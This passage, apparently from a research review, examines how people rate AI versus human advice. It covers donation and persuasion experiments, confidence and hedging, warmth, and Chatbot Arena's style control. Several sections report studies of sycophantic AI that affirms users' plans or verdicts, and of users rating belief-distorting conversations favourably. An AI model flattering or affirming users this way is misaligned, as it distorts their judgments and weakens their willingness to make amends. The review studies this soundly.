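The differences by believed author are also confounded by actual authorship. In personal dilemmas, raters liked the newer model's answers and often recognised them, so the answers they attributed to an AI included many they agreed with. This could explain why believed authorship seemed to matter much less there (d = 0.11) than with the older model (d = 0.84). The researchers already have the data to analyse actual and believed authorship together, which would help to separate their effects but would not show whether suspicion of AI authorship lowers agreement or disagreement raises suspicion.

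### Rewriting as a style control

Asking a model to imitate an expert can give it better reasons as well as a different voice. Rewriting has the advantage that the researcher can compare the original answer with the new version. But the comparison isolates style only if the rewriter keeps the substance, and the instructions in Garcia's study made this difficult.

One of the older model's justifications concerned killing an eldest son to save the rest of the family. It argued that killing is never an appropriate solution, that human life is inherently valuable, and that nobody should have to choose which life to sacrifice. It ran to about 330 characters, almost three times the limit for the rewritten text. A version that followed the rules might read:

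> its never ok to kill your own child, every life has value

This invented version keeps the verdict and two of the reasons but omits the objection to forcing such a choice on anyone. If raters agreed with it less, they might be reacting to the missing objection as much as to the missing apostrophe. Moral arguments often depend on ideas such as rights and fairness, so it is especially hard to avoid abstract concepts in them without losing substance. Adding typos without shortening the text would have tested fluency more cleanly, and shortening it without adding typos would have shown the effect of length, though still with some loss of content.

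Researchers can also rewrite human text to read more like a model's. In *When AI Gives Advice*, a model edited popular Reddit comments, and raters found the edited advice clearer, more supportive and more effective. This closed much of the gap with GPT-4o's own advice, but the model had also added advice to the comments, so the gain did not come from style alone. Raters flagged advice that began as GPT-4o's text as AI-written about a quarter of the time, and flagged the edited human comments less often. They flagged the short version, which they ranked last, least often of all.

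## Live advice on a charity donation

In most of the experiments so far, raters read finished texts about other people's problems and made no decisions of their own. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants had a decision to make about real money and a live adviser to discuss it with. The AI adviser was ChatGPT-5.5, a far newer model than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions that received most of the ratings above.

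### Splitting £97

Each decision-maker entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. The researchers promised to carry out the decision of anyone who won. They randomly assigned people to discuss the choice in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide without advice. The human and AI advisers had nearly the same brief, and the researchers told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to a person or an AI.

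The final sample of 572 people includes the human advisers. The published statistics imply 423 decision-makers, of whom 150 talked to a person, 144 to the AI and 129 to nobody. People in the two advice groups named a provisional amount before the chat.

The table compares the two advice groups. The values of Cohen's d in the last three rows are calculated from the published figures.

| Measure | AI adviser | Human adviser | Cohen's d |
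|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser was rational (1–7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | 0.98 |
| Adviser was trustworthy (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Advice was convincing | 5.01 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| Quality of the advice | 3.72 | 2.63 | 0.89 |
| Information about the charity was reliable | 4.59 | 3.21 | 0.77 |
| Adviser agreed with and reassured the participant (1–7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | 0.63 |
| Advice changed the participant's mind | 2.92 | 2.43 | 0.27 |
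| Adviser's words per conversation | 525 | 64.5 | 2.6 |
| Average amount recommended | £36.7 | £35.9 | 0.05 |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | −0.11 |

The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, though its conversations were shorter on average (4.1 minutes against 5.2). People who received no advice donated £30.4 on average, and donations did not differ significantly between any of the three groups.

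### Matching amounts, different ratings

With the newspaper columns, raters might have chosen an answer simply because of the action it recommended. In the donation experiment, researchers could compare the amounts that advisers recommended. The averages were less than a pound apart, yet participants rated the AI almost a full standard deviation higher on rationality, trustworthiness, persuasiveness and quality, a gap that the size of the recommended donation can hardly explain.

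The match between the average recommendations is less certain than it looks, because many advisers never named an amount. The AI named one in 63.9% of its conversations and human advisers in 33.3% of theirs, leaving 92 AI recommendations and 50 human ones. With samples this small, the AI's true average could be anywhere from about £5 below the human average to £7 above it. A language model extracted the amounts from the transcripts, and the researchers did not check its results against a human coder's. Both kinds of adviser also read a brief with an example in which someone called Alice donates £47, which may have drawn the two averages together.

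Advisers who recommend the same amount on average can also differ in how well each recommendation suits the person who receives it. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, whether they prompted it as a participant or as an adviser. In conversation, it recommended a little over a third of that on average. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model came to resemble the human advisers by accommodating the user's perspective. If it matched its recommendation to each user's plan more closely than the human advisers did, users would have welcomed its advice more, even though the average was the same.

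The donation results rule out a large difference between the effects of AI and human advice, but not a small one. The published test implies that people advised by the AI gave between £8 less and £3 more than people advised by a human. A difference of £8 is about a third of a standard deviation, much smaller than the gap in ratings. AI advice may have reduced giving somewhat compared with no advice. The AI group gave £4.6 less than the control group, and the Bayes factor favours no difference by only 2.4 to 1.

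Advice may have had so little effect because people who received it had already named a provisional amount and felt committed to it. That amount accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. The control group never had to name one. Participants reported that the AI had changed their minds slightly more than a human adviser had, but average donations in the two advice groups were no different after allowing for the provisional amount. Average confidence in the decision was 82.7 after talking to the AI, 83.4 after talking to a person and 78.7 without advice, and these differences were not significant.

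### Rivals to a style explanation

One possible explanation is that participants took the style of the advice, 525 fluent words, as a sign of effort and competence, and so admired the adviser whatever it recommended. This would account for the large gap in ratings and the lack of a gap in donations, but so would several other explanations.

The AI's extra words added substance. Maier's team had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, code the transcripts for features such as whether the adviser shared facts about the charity. A research assistant independently coded a tenth of the transcripts, and the team dropped the features on which the assistant and the model agreed poorly. The AI's odds of sharing facts were 3.8 times those of the human advisers, and its odds of justifying a recommendation were about ten times theirs. Some human advisers made little effort. The codebook's example is an adviser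 who answers "yes exactly" when someone admits to knowing nothing about the charity. Participants who gave such an adviser a low score were judging the advice, which would have deserved a low score in any style.

Participants also helped to make the AI's replies long. They asked it more factual and ethical questions than they asked human advisers, and more often requested advice outright. The length of a reply in a live chat therefore depends partly on what the person wanted to know, unlike the length of a newspaper column, which its readers can't influence.

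Another possible explanation is affirmation. The team coded for it using instructions that Cheng and colleagues wrote for a study of AI that affirms its users. The AI endorsed the person's plans, openly or by building on them, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Both the AI and the human advisers almost never challenged people outright. An adviser who endorses what people already intend to do could get good ratings without changing their behaviour, which is the pattern in the data.

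The correlations suggest that affirmation explains only a small part of the ratings, though. Among people advised by the AI, feeling agreed with and reassured correlated at 0.11 with finding the adviser rational and at 0.25 with rating the advice highly, compared with 0.27 and 0.32 for human advisers. Even if these correlations were entirely causal, the AI's lead of 0.63 standard deviations in affirmation would account for at most about 0.2 of the roughly 0.9 standard deviations by which it led on each rating. This rough estimate misses any affirmation that participants did not notice.

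Participants also knew that they were talking to an AI. In earlier experiments, an AI label usually lowered ratings of advice. Medical Economics describes a University of Kent study in which people preferred human moral advisers to AI ones even when the advice was identical. The label alone is therefore unlikely to explain ChatGPT-5.5's lead, but it may have raised the rationality ratings because of how the survey phrased those questions. Participants said how far they had "expected" the human's or the algorithm's judgment to be logical, rational and objective, and many people expect that of any algorithm, whatever it writes. The trustworthiness questions did not mention expectations, and the gap there was almost as large (0.92, against 0.98 for rationality), so stereotypes about algorithms are at most part of the explanation.

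Everyone who talked to the AI believed it was an AI, but only 64% of people advised by a human believed their adviser was human, even though the researchers had promised not to deceive them. This doubt may have lowered the human advisers' ratings. When the researchers kept only those in the human-advised group who believed their adviser was human, the main results held, but three smaller differences, in annoyance, exaggeration and changing the participant's mind, disappeared. This check is useful but imperfect because people formed their belief during the chat, and those who believed their adviser was human may have had advisers who wrote more naturally or helpfully.

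### What happens when the AI has to be brief

Maier's team did not control length. Their two advice groups differed in word count, the facts and reasons given, the amount of affirmation and the identity of the adviser, so the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed to the gap in ratings.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limited the length of an AI's messages in live conversation. Participants discussed British policy with an AI or a human who was trying to change their view, and did not know which it was. The AI normally wrote about 294 words a message. In one condition, the researchers held it to the pace of elite competitive debaters, about 55 words a message with a 90-second delay. Ratings of how strong its arguments were, and of how much participants had learned, fell by about 12 points out of 100,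 and ratings of how far participants felt understood fell by about 7.

These drops can't be attributed to length alone either, because the brief AI also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. When the researchers entered both measures in one model, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. This suggests that content mattered, but it doesn't show that the content was good. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Similarly, participants in the donation experiment found the AI's information about the charity more reliable, but the coders recorded whether an adviser shared facts without checking them.

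### Ratings and behaviour

A conversation with an AI can still change how much people donate. Hackenburg and Wagner's team also had Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers ask participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and people who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger, so their ratings matched their behaviour in this case. But this AI was instructed to persuade, whereas ChatGPT-5.5 was instructed only to discuss the decision, and the amounts were much smaller than in the ChatGPT-5.5 experiment. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

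Human advice can also influence people more than AI advice does. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, studied three economic games that measure cooperation and generosity. Players preferred human advice to AI advice and were more willing to pay for it. They also behaved more cooperatively and generously when they received human advice, which was more specific and focused more on social norms.

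In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but both were equally good at changing participants' judgments about everyday moral dilemmas. In Maier's experiment, the ratings favoured the AI instead, but there was also no difference in influence.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, compared people's impressions of AI conversations with their actions. They tested 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type on people whom they asked to sign a real petition. In the combinations where participants said they had learned more, their support for the petition rose more (r = 0.87), but they were no more likely to sign it (r = −0.15).

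### Following advice and feeling better

People may follow advice without ending up better off. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a health, work or relationship problem or, in a control group, about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. They reported a greater improvement in well-being than those who had not followed it, but that comparison alone does not show that the advice worked.

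The control group makes this reading doubtful, because people who followed the AI's suggestions about hobbies showed at least as large a difference. People who follow advice may be more willing to make changes in their lives, whatever the advice is about. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, and at the follow-up they were no better off than the hobby group.

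Participants' ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not predict whether they followed it, but their stated intention to follow it and their surprise at it did. The AI's messages averaged about the same length for participants who followed the advice and those who did not. These findings rely on participants' own reports of what they did, and Luettgau's team had no human advisers for comparison. Maier's team had human advisers and studied a real decision, but did not later measure whether people were glad of it.

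High ratings, changed behaviour and better outcomes are therefore separate findings, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. This also applies to ratings from actual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and found that users tended to rate conversations favourably when these could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were lower when the transcript showed that the AI had actually distorted a user's value judgments or actions, often with signs of regret. Users who had apparently come to believe something false generally seemed unaware of it, so their ratings would not reflect the mistake.

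## Confident, hedged, warm and formal advice

The AI and human advisers in the donation experiment differed in several ways at once. Other researchers have kept the recommendation the same, or nearly the same, and varied how confident or warm the adviser sounds. Most of them studied forecasts and factual questions, which have correct answers, so they could check whether raters trusted the correct ones. Fewer experiments have tested moral advice, and those have varied warmth more than confidence.

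### Sure advisers and uncertain advice

The "confidence heuristic" is psychologists' term for the assumption that people who sound surer know more. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), which reports three experiments with college students. Two fictional financial advisers estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks given a 70% chance, for example, rose about 70% of the time. The other made more extreme estimates than the results justified. *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early announcement of the findings from Wake Forest University, adds that there were 24 stocks and that both advisers got the same number right. Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

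The students also thought the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions. Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is reasonable if more confident people usually do know more, but it also rewards overconfidence.

Price and Stone compared bold estimates with cautious ones, both given as percentages, but did not test an adviser who admits to being unsure. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons did so in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which covers 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. The advice they received was always good because it was based on betting markets.

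*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020) describes research that distinguished unsure advisers from uncertain advice. An unsure adviser says "I am not sure, but I think" and then names a winner. An adviser who gives uncertain advice says, without expressing self-doubt, that the Chicago Cubs have a 57 percent chance of winning. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but they did not mark down uncertain advice. They rated an exact percentage higher than a flat prediction that the Cubs would win, and were just as likely to follow it.

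The economist's blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes a study in which participants chose between an adviser who predicted the winner outright and one who gave an approximate percentage. The adviser who gave the percentage was chosen by 83.8% of participants when presented first and 82.4% when presented second. In a later series of studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) put confidence intervals around numerical estimates. In all but one study, participants were at least slightly more likely to adopt the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval.

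There was one exception in the 2018 studies. Participants gave lower ratings to the advice that a team would "probably" win than to the flat prediction, but they did not mind hearing that the team was "more likely" to win. This matters for moral advice because moral hedges are almost always verbal rather than numerical. If "probably" and "more likely" can have different effects in a baseball forecast, we can't assume that "it may depend" will have the same effect as either.

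The preference for confidence may also depend on the rater. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, by contrast, people who enjoy thinking showed signs of a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser than others had. Both findings may be right, since enjoying thinking is not the same as being reflective, but a study's choice of raters could affect the direction of the bias as well as its size.

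### Assertive errors in model answers

A preference for confident advisers does the most harm when it hides mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether this happens with answers from five language models, including Meta's Llama 2 13B and two of Cohere's Command models. The tasks were to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. The researchers added hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Two other hidden instructions were to use simple or complex language.

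One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, using Google or Wikipedia. Other groups rated the answers' overall quality or assertiveness. The researchers also checked a subset for errors. The table shows the share of answers with factual errors according to the crowdworkers and according to the researchers, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
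| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors a little more than half as often as the researchers did in the cautious answers, and about a tenth as often in the assertive ones. The researchers found more errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported fewer.

The researchers' own percentages are rough. They checked 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 for each instruction, and 12.5% and 24.6% would fit 6 errors in 48 answers and 14 in 57. They also knew what they were testing, and say their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The instructions changed more than tone, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

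Assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality (0.68), but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The question used to measure assertiveness asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and people naturally find good answers persuasive. Complex language apparently hid errors less well than an assertive tone did. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% of the answers written in complex language and 5.1% of those in simple language.

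*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied confidence and length separately. In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Google's PaLM2 gave to exam or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Each answer came in one of nine versions. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths of these three were 115, 34 and 9 words.

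Stated confidence and explanation length both changed people's estimates. People trusted "sure" more than "somewhat sure" and "somewhat sure" more than "not sure", with a Bayes factor above 100 for each difference. Long explanations led to more trust than short ones (a Bayes factor of 25), and short ones led to more trust than none (a Bayes factor above 100).

It is reasonable for people to lower their estimate that an answer is right when they read "I am not sure", provided that the model is unsure when it writes this. The effect of length is harder to defend, because long explanations made people surer of the answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that people gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with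 none.

Accurate hedges helped people judge when to trust the model. The researchers picked out the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability for its answer, so that it hedged when that probability was low. In these trials, people's trust was a better guide to which answers were right. But this did not help them answer the exam questions, probably because they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time and knew little about the subjects.

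This experiment also shows how hard it is to change confidence alone. One exam question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible since they are stuck together. The instruction had changed the reasoning as well as the confidence. The versions without an explanation avoid this problem because they differ only in a few words.

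### Warm and formal chatbots on moral dilemmas

Experiments on moral advice don't have the answer key that these two relied on, so researchers have measured what people think of the adviser. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao ran such an experiment with 447 people from a Chinese survey platform, mostly young, urban and well educated. Dolan (2026) describes it in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*.

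Participants first talked with a chatbot for about six minutes about stress and how to cope with it. The chatbot was either warm, using emojis and expressions of care, or formal, efficient and logical, which the researchers called competent. Participants then read a moral dilemma in which either lives were at stake or the harm was less serious. The chatbot gave a prewritten recommendation either to accept a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or to refuse to cause any harm. Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness and its capacity for moral choice and moral emotion.

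Tone had little effect by itself. People did not consistently credit the warm chatbot with more moral emotion or the formal one with more moral agency. In the less serious dilemmas, they tended to trust the warm chatbot more and to credit it with more moral emotion. In the life-or-death dilemmas, they credited the formal chatbot with more moral agency and moral emotion, especially when it recommended the trade-off.

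Unlike most of the experiments with real columnists, this design changes the tone while keeping the recommendation the same. But if the groups were equal, each of the eight combinations of tone, recommendation and severity had about 56 people, which is few for detecting an effect that depends on all three. Dolan gives the direction of the effects but not their size. The tone was set mainly in the earlier chat, so the experiment shows how a first impression of an adviser affects how people receive its moral advice. Rewording the advice itself might have a different effect.

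Still, the pattern gives reason not to assume that warmth always helps. Raters might prefer a gentle tone in a study of letters about weddings and quarrels, but a less gentle one in a study about organ transplants. Both studies would be measuring how well the tone fits the topic, and a rater who thinks emojis are out of place in advice about a death may well be right.

In a separate study, *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), Liew, Tan and colleagues surveyed 758 people, most of them Malaysian students aged 18 to 20. They asked respondents to imagine consulting a chatbot like ChatGPT about sensitive personal matters, such as abortion, consent or a conflict between religion and a personal choice. Without reading any advice, respondents rated how likeable, intelligent, humanlike and alive such chatbots seem, how far the chatbots act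 on their own, and how well they can tell right from wrong.

The researchers estimated how strongly each rating predicted the others, holding the rest constant. Respondents who rated the chatbot one standard deviation higher on likeability rated its morality about 0.21 standard deviations higher. For intelligence, the figure was 0.20. Neither rating predicted whether respondents saw the chatbot as acting on its own. People may therefore credit a pleasant, clever chatbot with moral competence without thinking that it has a will. Explaining Aharoni's results by style requires this halo effect, but a survey can't show that it is causal. People who already trust chatbots on moral questions may find them more likeable for that reason.

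Liew and colleagues also asked respondents to rate whether chatbots "communicate smoothly and elegantly", the item closest to fluency among five questions about how humanlike chatbots are. They dropped it from the results because it fitted poorly with the others, and suggest that students may see smooth writing as something any chatbot does. If so, fluency might be too ordinary to change an experienced user's impression of chatbots in general, though it could still affect a comparison between two texts.

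Experiments give firmer support to the idea that people infer morality from intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, a series of nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, found that people who were led to think an AI was highly intelligent also expected it to be more moral. Aharoni's raters gave GPT-4 its highest scores for intelligence. They may have taken its prose as a sign of intelligence and inferred morality from that, which could explain some of its lead on virtue.

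### Affirming replies in two styles

Warm advice often also approves of what the asker did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied warmth and approval independently in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them too much.

In the experiment on style, 804 Americans each imagined being the poster in one of four disputes. These came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all four, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed what the poster had done or sided with the forum. The reply was also either warm, informal and humanlike, or neutral and machine-like. Participants then wrote a message to the other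 person in the dispute and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

A second experiment, with 801 people, used only the neutral replies and told participants either that a person had written them or that an AI had. In a third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model set up either to affirm them or not to. The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming reply in scale points.

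| Outcome | Style varied | Source label varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for more advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Style had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends, either directly or by changing the effect of affirmation. It did not significantly change their ratings of quality either. Its one detectable effect was on moral trust, the belief that the adviser has integrity. Affirmation raised this trust by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral. If the 0.61 in the table is the gain for neutral replies, as the form of the analysis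 suggests, warmth removed nearly all of it. Perhaps approval seems more principled from an adviser that does not sound eager to please. However, the result only just reached significance, with a confidence interval running from −1.14 to almost zero.

The experiment rules out a large effect of warmth on perceived quality but not a small one. Judging by the margin of error for affirmation, it could detect a difference between warm and neutral replies only if that difference was at least about a third of a point. Affirmation made a difference of about two-thirds of a point, so the verdict almost certainly mattered more than the tone. In the second experiment, replies labelled as human scored 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for moral trust than the same replies labelled as AI, but the label did not change what participants thought of their own conduct.

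Cheng and colleagues therefore add a concern about substance to the dispute over style. Participants gave higher ratings to advice that said they were right, even though other people had overwhelmingly rejected that verdict. Reddit's users can be wrong, but the researchers got similar results with judgments by paid online workers. This preference would remain even if two pieces of advice were matched perfectly for length, fluency and tone. It is probably strongest when raters are asking for advice themselves, as in the live chat, and weaker when they read about strangers, as in the studies by Aharoni, Howe and the Wharton team.

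The researchers tried a neutral verdict but left it out. Participants often took it as approval. A reply that avoids judging the asker can therefore come across as approval, which matters for how we classify cautious advice.

### Calibrated and evasive hedging

A hedge in a factual answer is an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and checking many answers can show whether such estimates are accurate. Hedges in moral advice cannot be checked this way, and they can also have different meanings. The adviser may lack a fact about the case, see a real conflict between two obligations, or want to avoid taking a side.

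Suppose a woman's younger brother has dropped out of university and made her promise not to tell their parents, who are still paying his rent. She asks what to do. A confident adviser might write:

> Give your brother two weeks to tell your parents himself, and if he hasn't, tell them. They are paying his rent because they believe he is still a student. Your promise to keep his secret does not oblige you to help him take their money.

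A calibrated version of the same advice might read:

> I would give your brother two weeks to tell your parents himself. If he hasn't by then, I think you should tell them. They are paying for a lie, and that outweighs your promise, but only slightly. If he has good reason to fear your father's temper, I would keep quiet.

And an evasive version:

> You could give your brother a couple of weeks to tell your parents himself, and then think about whether you might want to tell them. Promises and honesty both matter, and every family is different. There is probably no single right answer here, and only you can decide what feels right.

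Each version has 52 words, so length cannot explain a preference among them. The first two make the same recommendation. In the second, "I think you should" lowers the expressed confidence without changing the reasons, so it is almost purely stylistic. But "not by much" is a claim about how strong the promise is, which another adviser could dispute. The remark about the father is clearly substantive, because it names the fact that would reverse the advice, and the sister is in a position to know it.

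The evasive version mentions a conflict too, between promises and honesty, but does not apply it to the family. Its last two sentences would fit a letter about an affair or a forged reference just as well. As a rough test, a hedge is substantive if it depends on the details of the case and could be wrong about them, and evasive if it could go into almost any reply unchanged. The test is imperfect because a case can be so evenly balanced that "there is probably no single right answer" is the honest verdict. Even then, a good adviser would explain why the case is so close.

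The cautious version also leaves out part of the advice, suggesting that the sister wait two weeks but not recommending what to do afterwards. If she hoped to keep the secret, she may read the reply as permission, much as Cheng's participants read neutral replies as approval. An experimenter who asked a model to make the first version "less confident" could easily get the third, and so change the recommendation while meaning to change only the style.

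A confident reply can be inaccurate. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes research from Penn State University in which leading language models decided which of several patients should receive a single donated kidney. The researchers compared the models' choices with those people had made in earlier studies. The models showed little of the indecision that people express, and sounded confident when there was no clear right answer. GPT-4, by contrast, sometimes gave noncommittal replies to letter writers. Models may show less doubt when they have to choose between patients than when they can reply freely to an unhappy person.

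### Which way the bias runs

For forecasts and factual questions, most evidence suggests that people are biased towards advisers who sound sure of themselves, but do not generally prefer claims of certainty. If these findings hold for the letter about the brother, raters would mark down the evasive version and like the calibrated one at least as much as the confident one. This prediction is shaky because the calibrated version includes "I think", which sits somewhere between "I am not sure" and a plain statement, and because it expresses closeness in words, whereas the forecasts people liked best used a number.

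The evidence from moral advice is indirect and mixed. Appiah's clear instructions may have given him an advantage over GPT-4 on four dilemmas, but most of Howe's participants preferred GPT-4 to blunter columnists. Neither experiment compared confident, calibrated and evasive versions of the same recommendation, nor did those by Zhang and Zhao or by Cheng's team.

Confidence could also affect ratings differently on moral questions because raters usually already have an opinion. Someone with no view on tonight's baseball game has little reason to resent a confident forecast. But a rater who rejects the verdict because they believe a promise to a brother is sacred may find the confident version arrogant and the calibrated one fair, while a rater who agrees with the verdict may find the calibrated version weak. Confidence would then raise some ratings and lower others, and an average effect close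 to zero could conceal two strong, opposite effects. To detect them, researchers would have to ask raters for their own advice before showing them any replies, which the experiments with Appiah and the other columnists did not do.

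## Chatbot Arena and the statistical removal of style

Most experiments on moral advice compare a few dozen texts, too few to estimate the separate effects of length, layout and tone. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, has far more data. By 22 November 2026 it had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, according to Arena (2026), the company that runs it. The questions cover everything people ask chatbots, with no particular focus on moral advice. The operators have used the votes to estimate how much style helps an answer win, and they publish rankings that try to remove that effect.

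### From votes to scores

The site began as a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and the research group LMSYS ran it in its early years. It later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure. A user types any question, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for one of the answers. The models' names appear only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes cast after that do not affect the rankings. The operators also discard conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity. The voting is blind in much the same way as in the moral advice experiments, and it has the same weakness, because a regular user may recognise a model by how it writes.

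Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each AI model a single strength, β, and assumes that only the difference between two strengths affects who wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B)))

If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50%. The difference β_A − β_B is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly, through the opponents they share. It then converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings by multiplying them by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adding a constant. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

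Suppose models A and B give equally good answers, but A's style adds 0.2 to its log-odds of winning. A then wins 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%, of the votes. The basic formula has no term for style, so A's whole advantage counts as strength, and A scores about 35 points above B. That is a large gap among the best models. On the leaderboard of 22 November 2026, 34 points separated the first model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, from the fifteenth, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

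### Adding style to the formula

In August 2024, many users wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. In response, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model.

For every vote, LMSYS counted four things in each answer: its length in tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), its headers, its passages in bold and its lists. It turned each count into a relative difference between the two answers:

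z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the sum makes the measure proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens get a z of 0.02 and answers of 40 and 20 tokens get 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then normalised the differences, to make the four features comparable, and added them to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

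Each γ (gamma) is the weight of one style feature and is the same for every model. The computer estimates the weights and the strengths together. In the example above, it would ideally assign the 0.2 to the style terms and give A and B equal strengths. LMSYS interprets the remaining β as a model's strength with the effect of style removed.

The regression can distinguish a model's strength from the effect of length because each model's answers vary in length. If a model tends to win when its answer is unusually long for that pair of models, and to lose when it is unusually short, the length weight rises. The method is most open to error here, because a model may write more than usual on a question when it has more to say. Users may then vote for the extra content, and the regression would count that preference as an effect of length.

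The table gives the published weights from August 2024, along with later ones from an April 2025 analysis that also included tone and emojis.

| Feature | Length only | Formatting only | Length and formatting | With tone and emojis (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

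Length has by far the largest effect of any feature. If LMSYS normalised by standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 56%, which is equivalent to some 43 points. The same advantage in lists is equivalent to about five points. Formatting seems more important when length is left out, probably because long answers also contain more lists and bold text. A study that measured only formatting would therefore have attributed much of the effect of length to formatting.

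### Which models moved

Before the adjustment, five models shared sixth place in the overall ranking, and afterwards they ranged from fourth to eighteenth. The table shows these five and Claude 3 Opus in the overall ranking and in one based on harder prompts.

| Model | Overall | Harder prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
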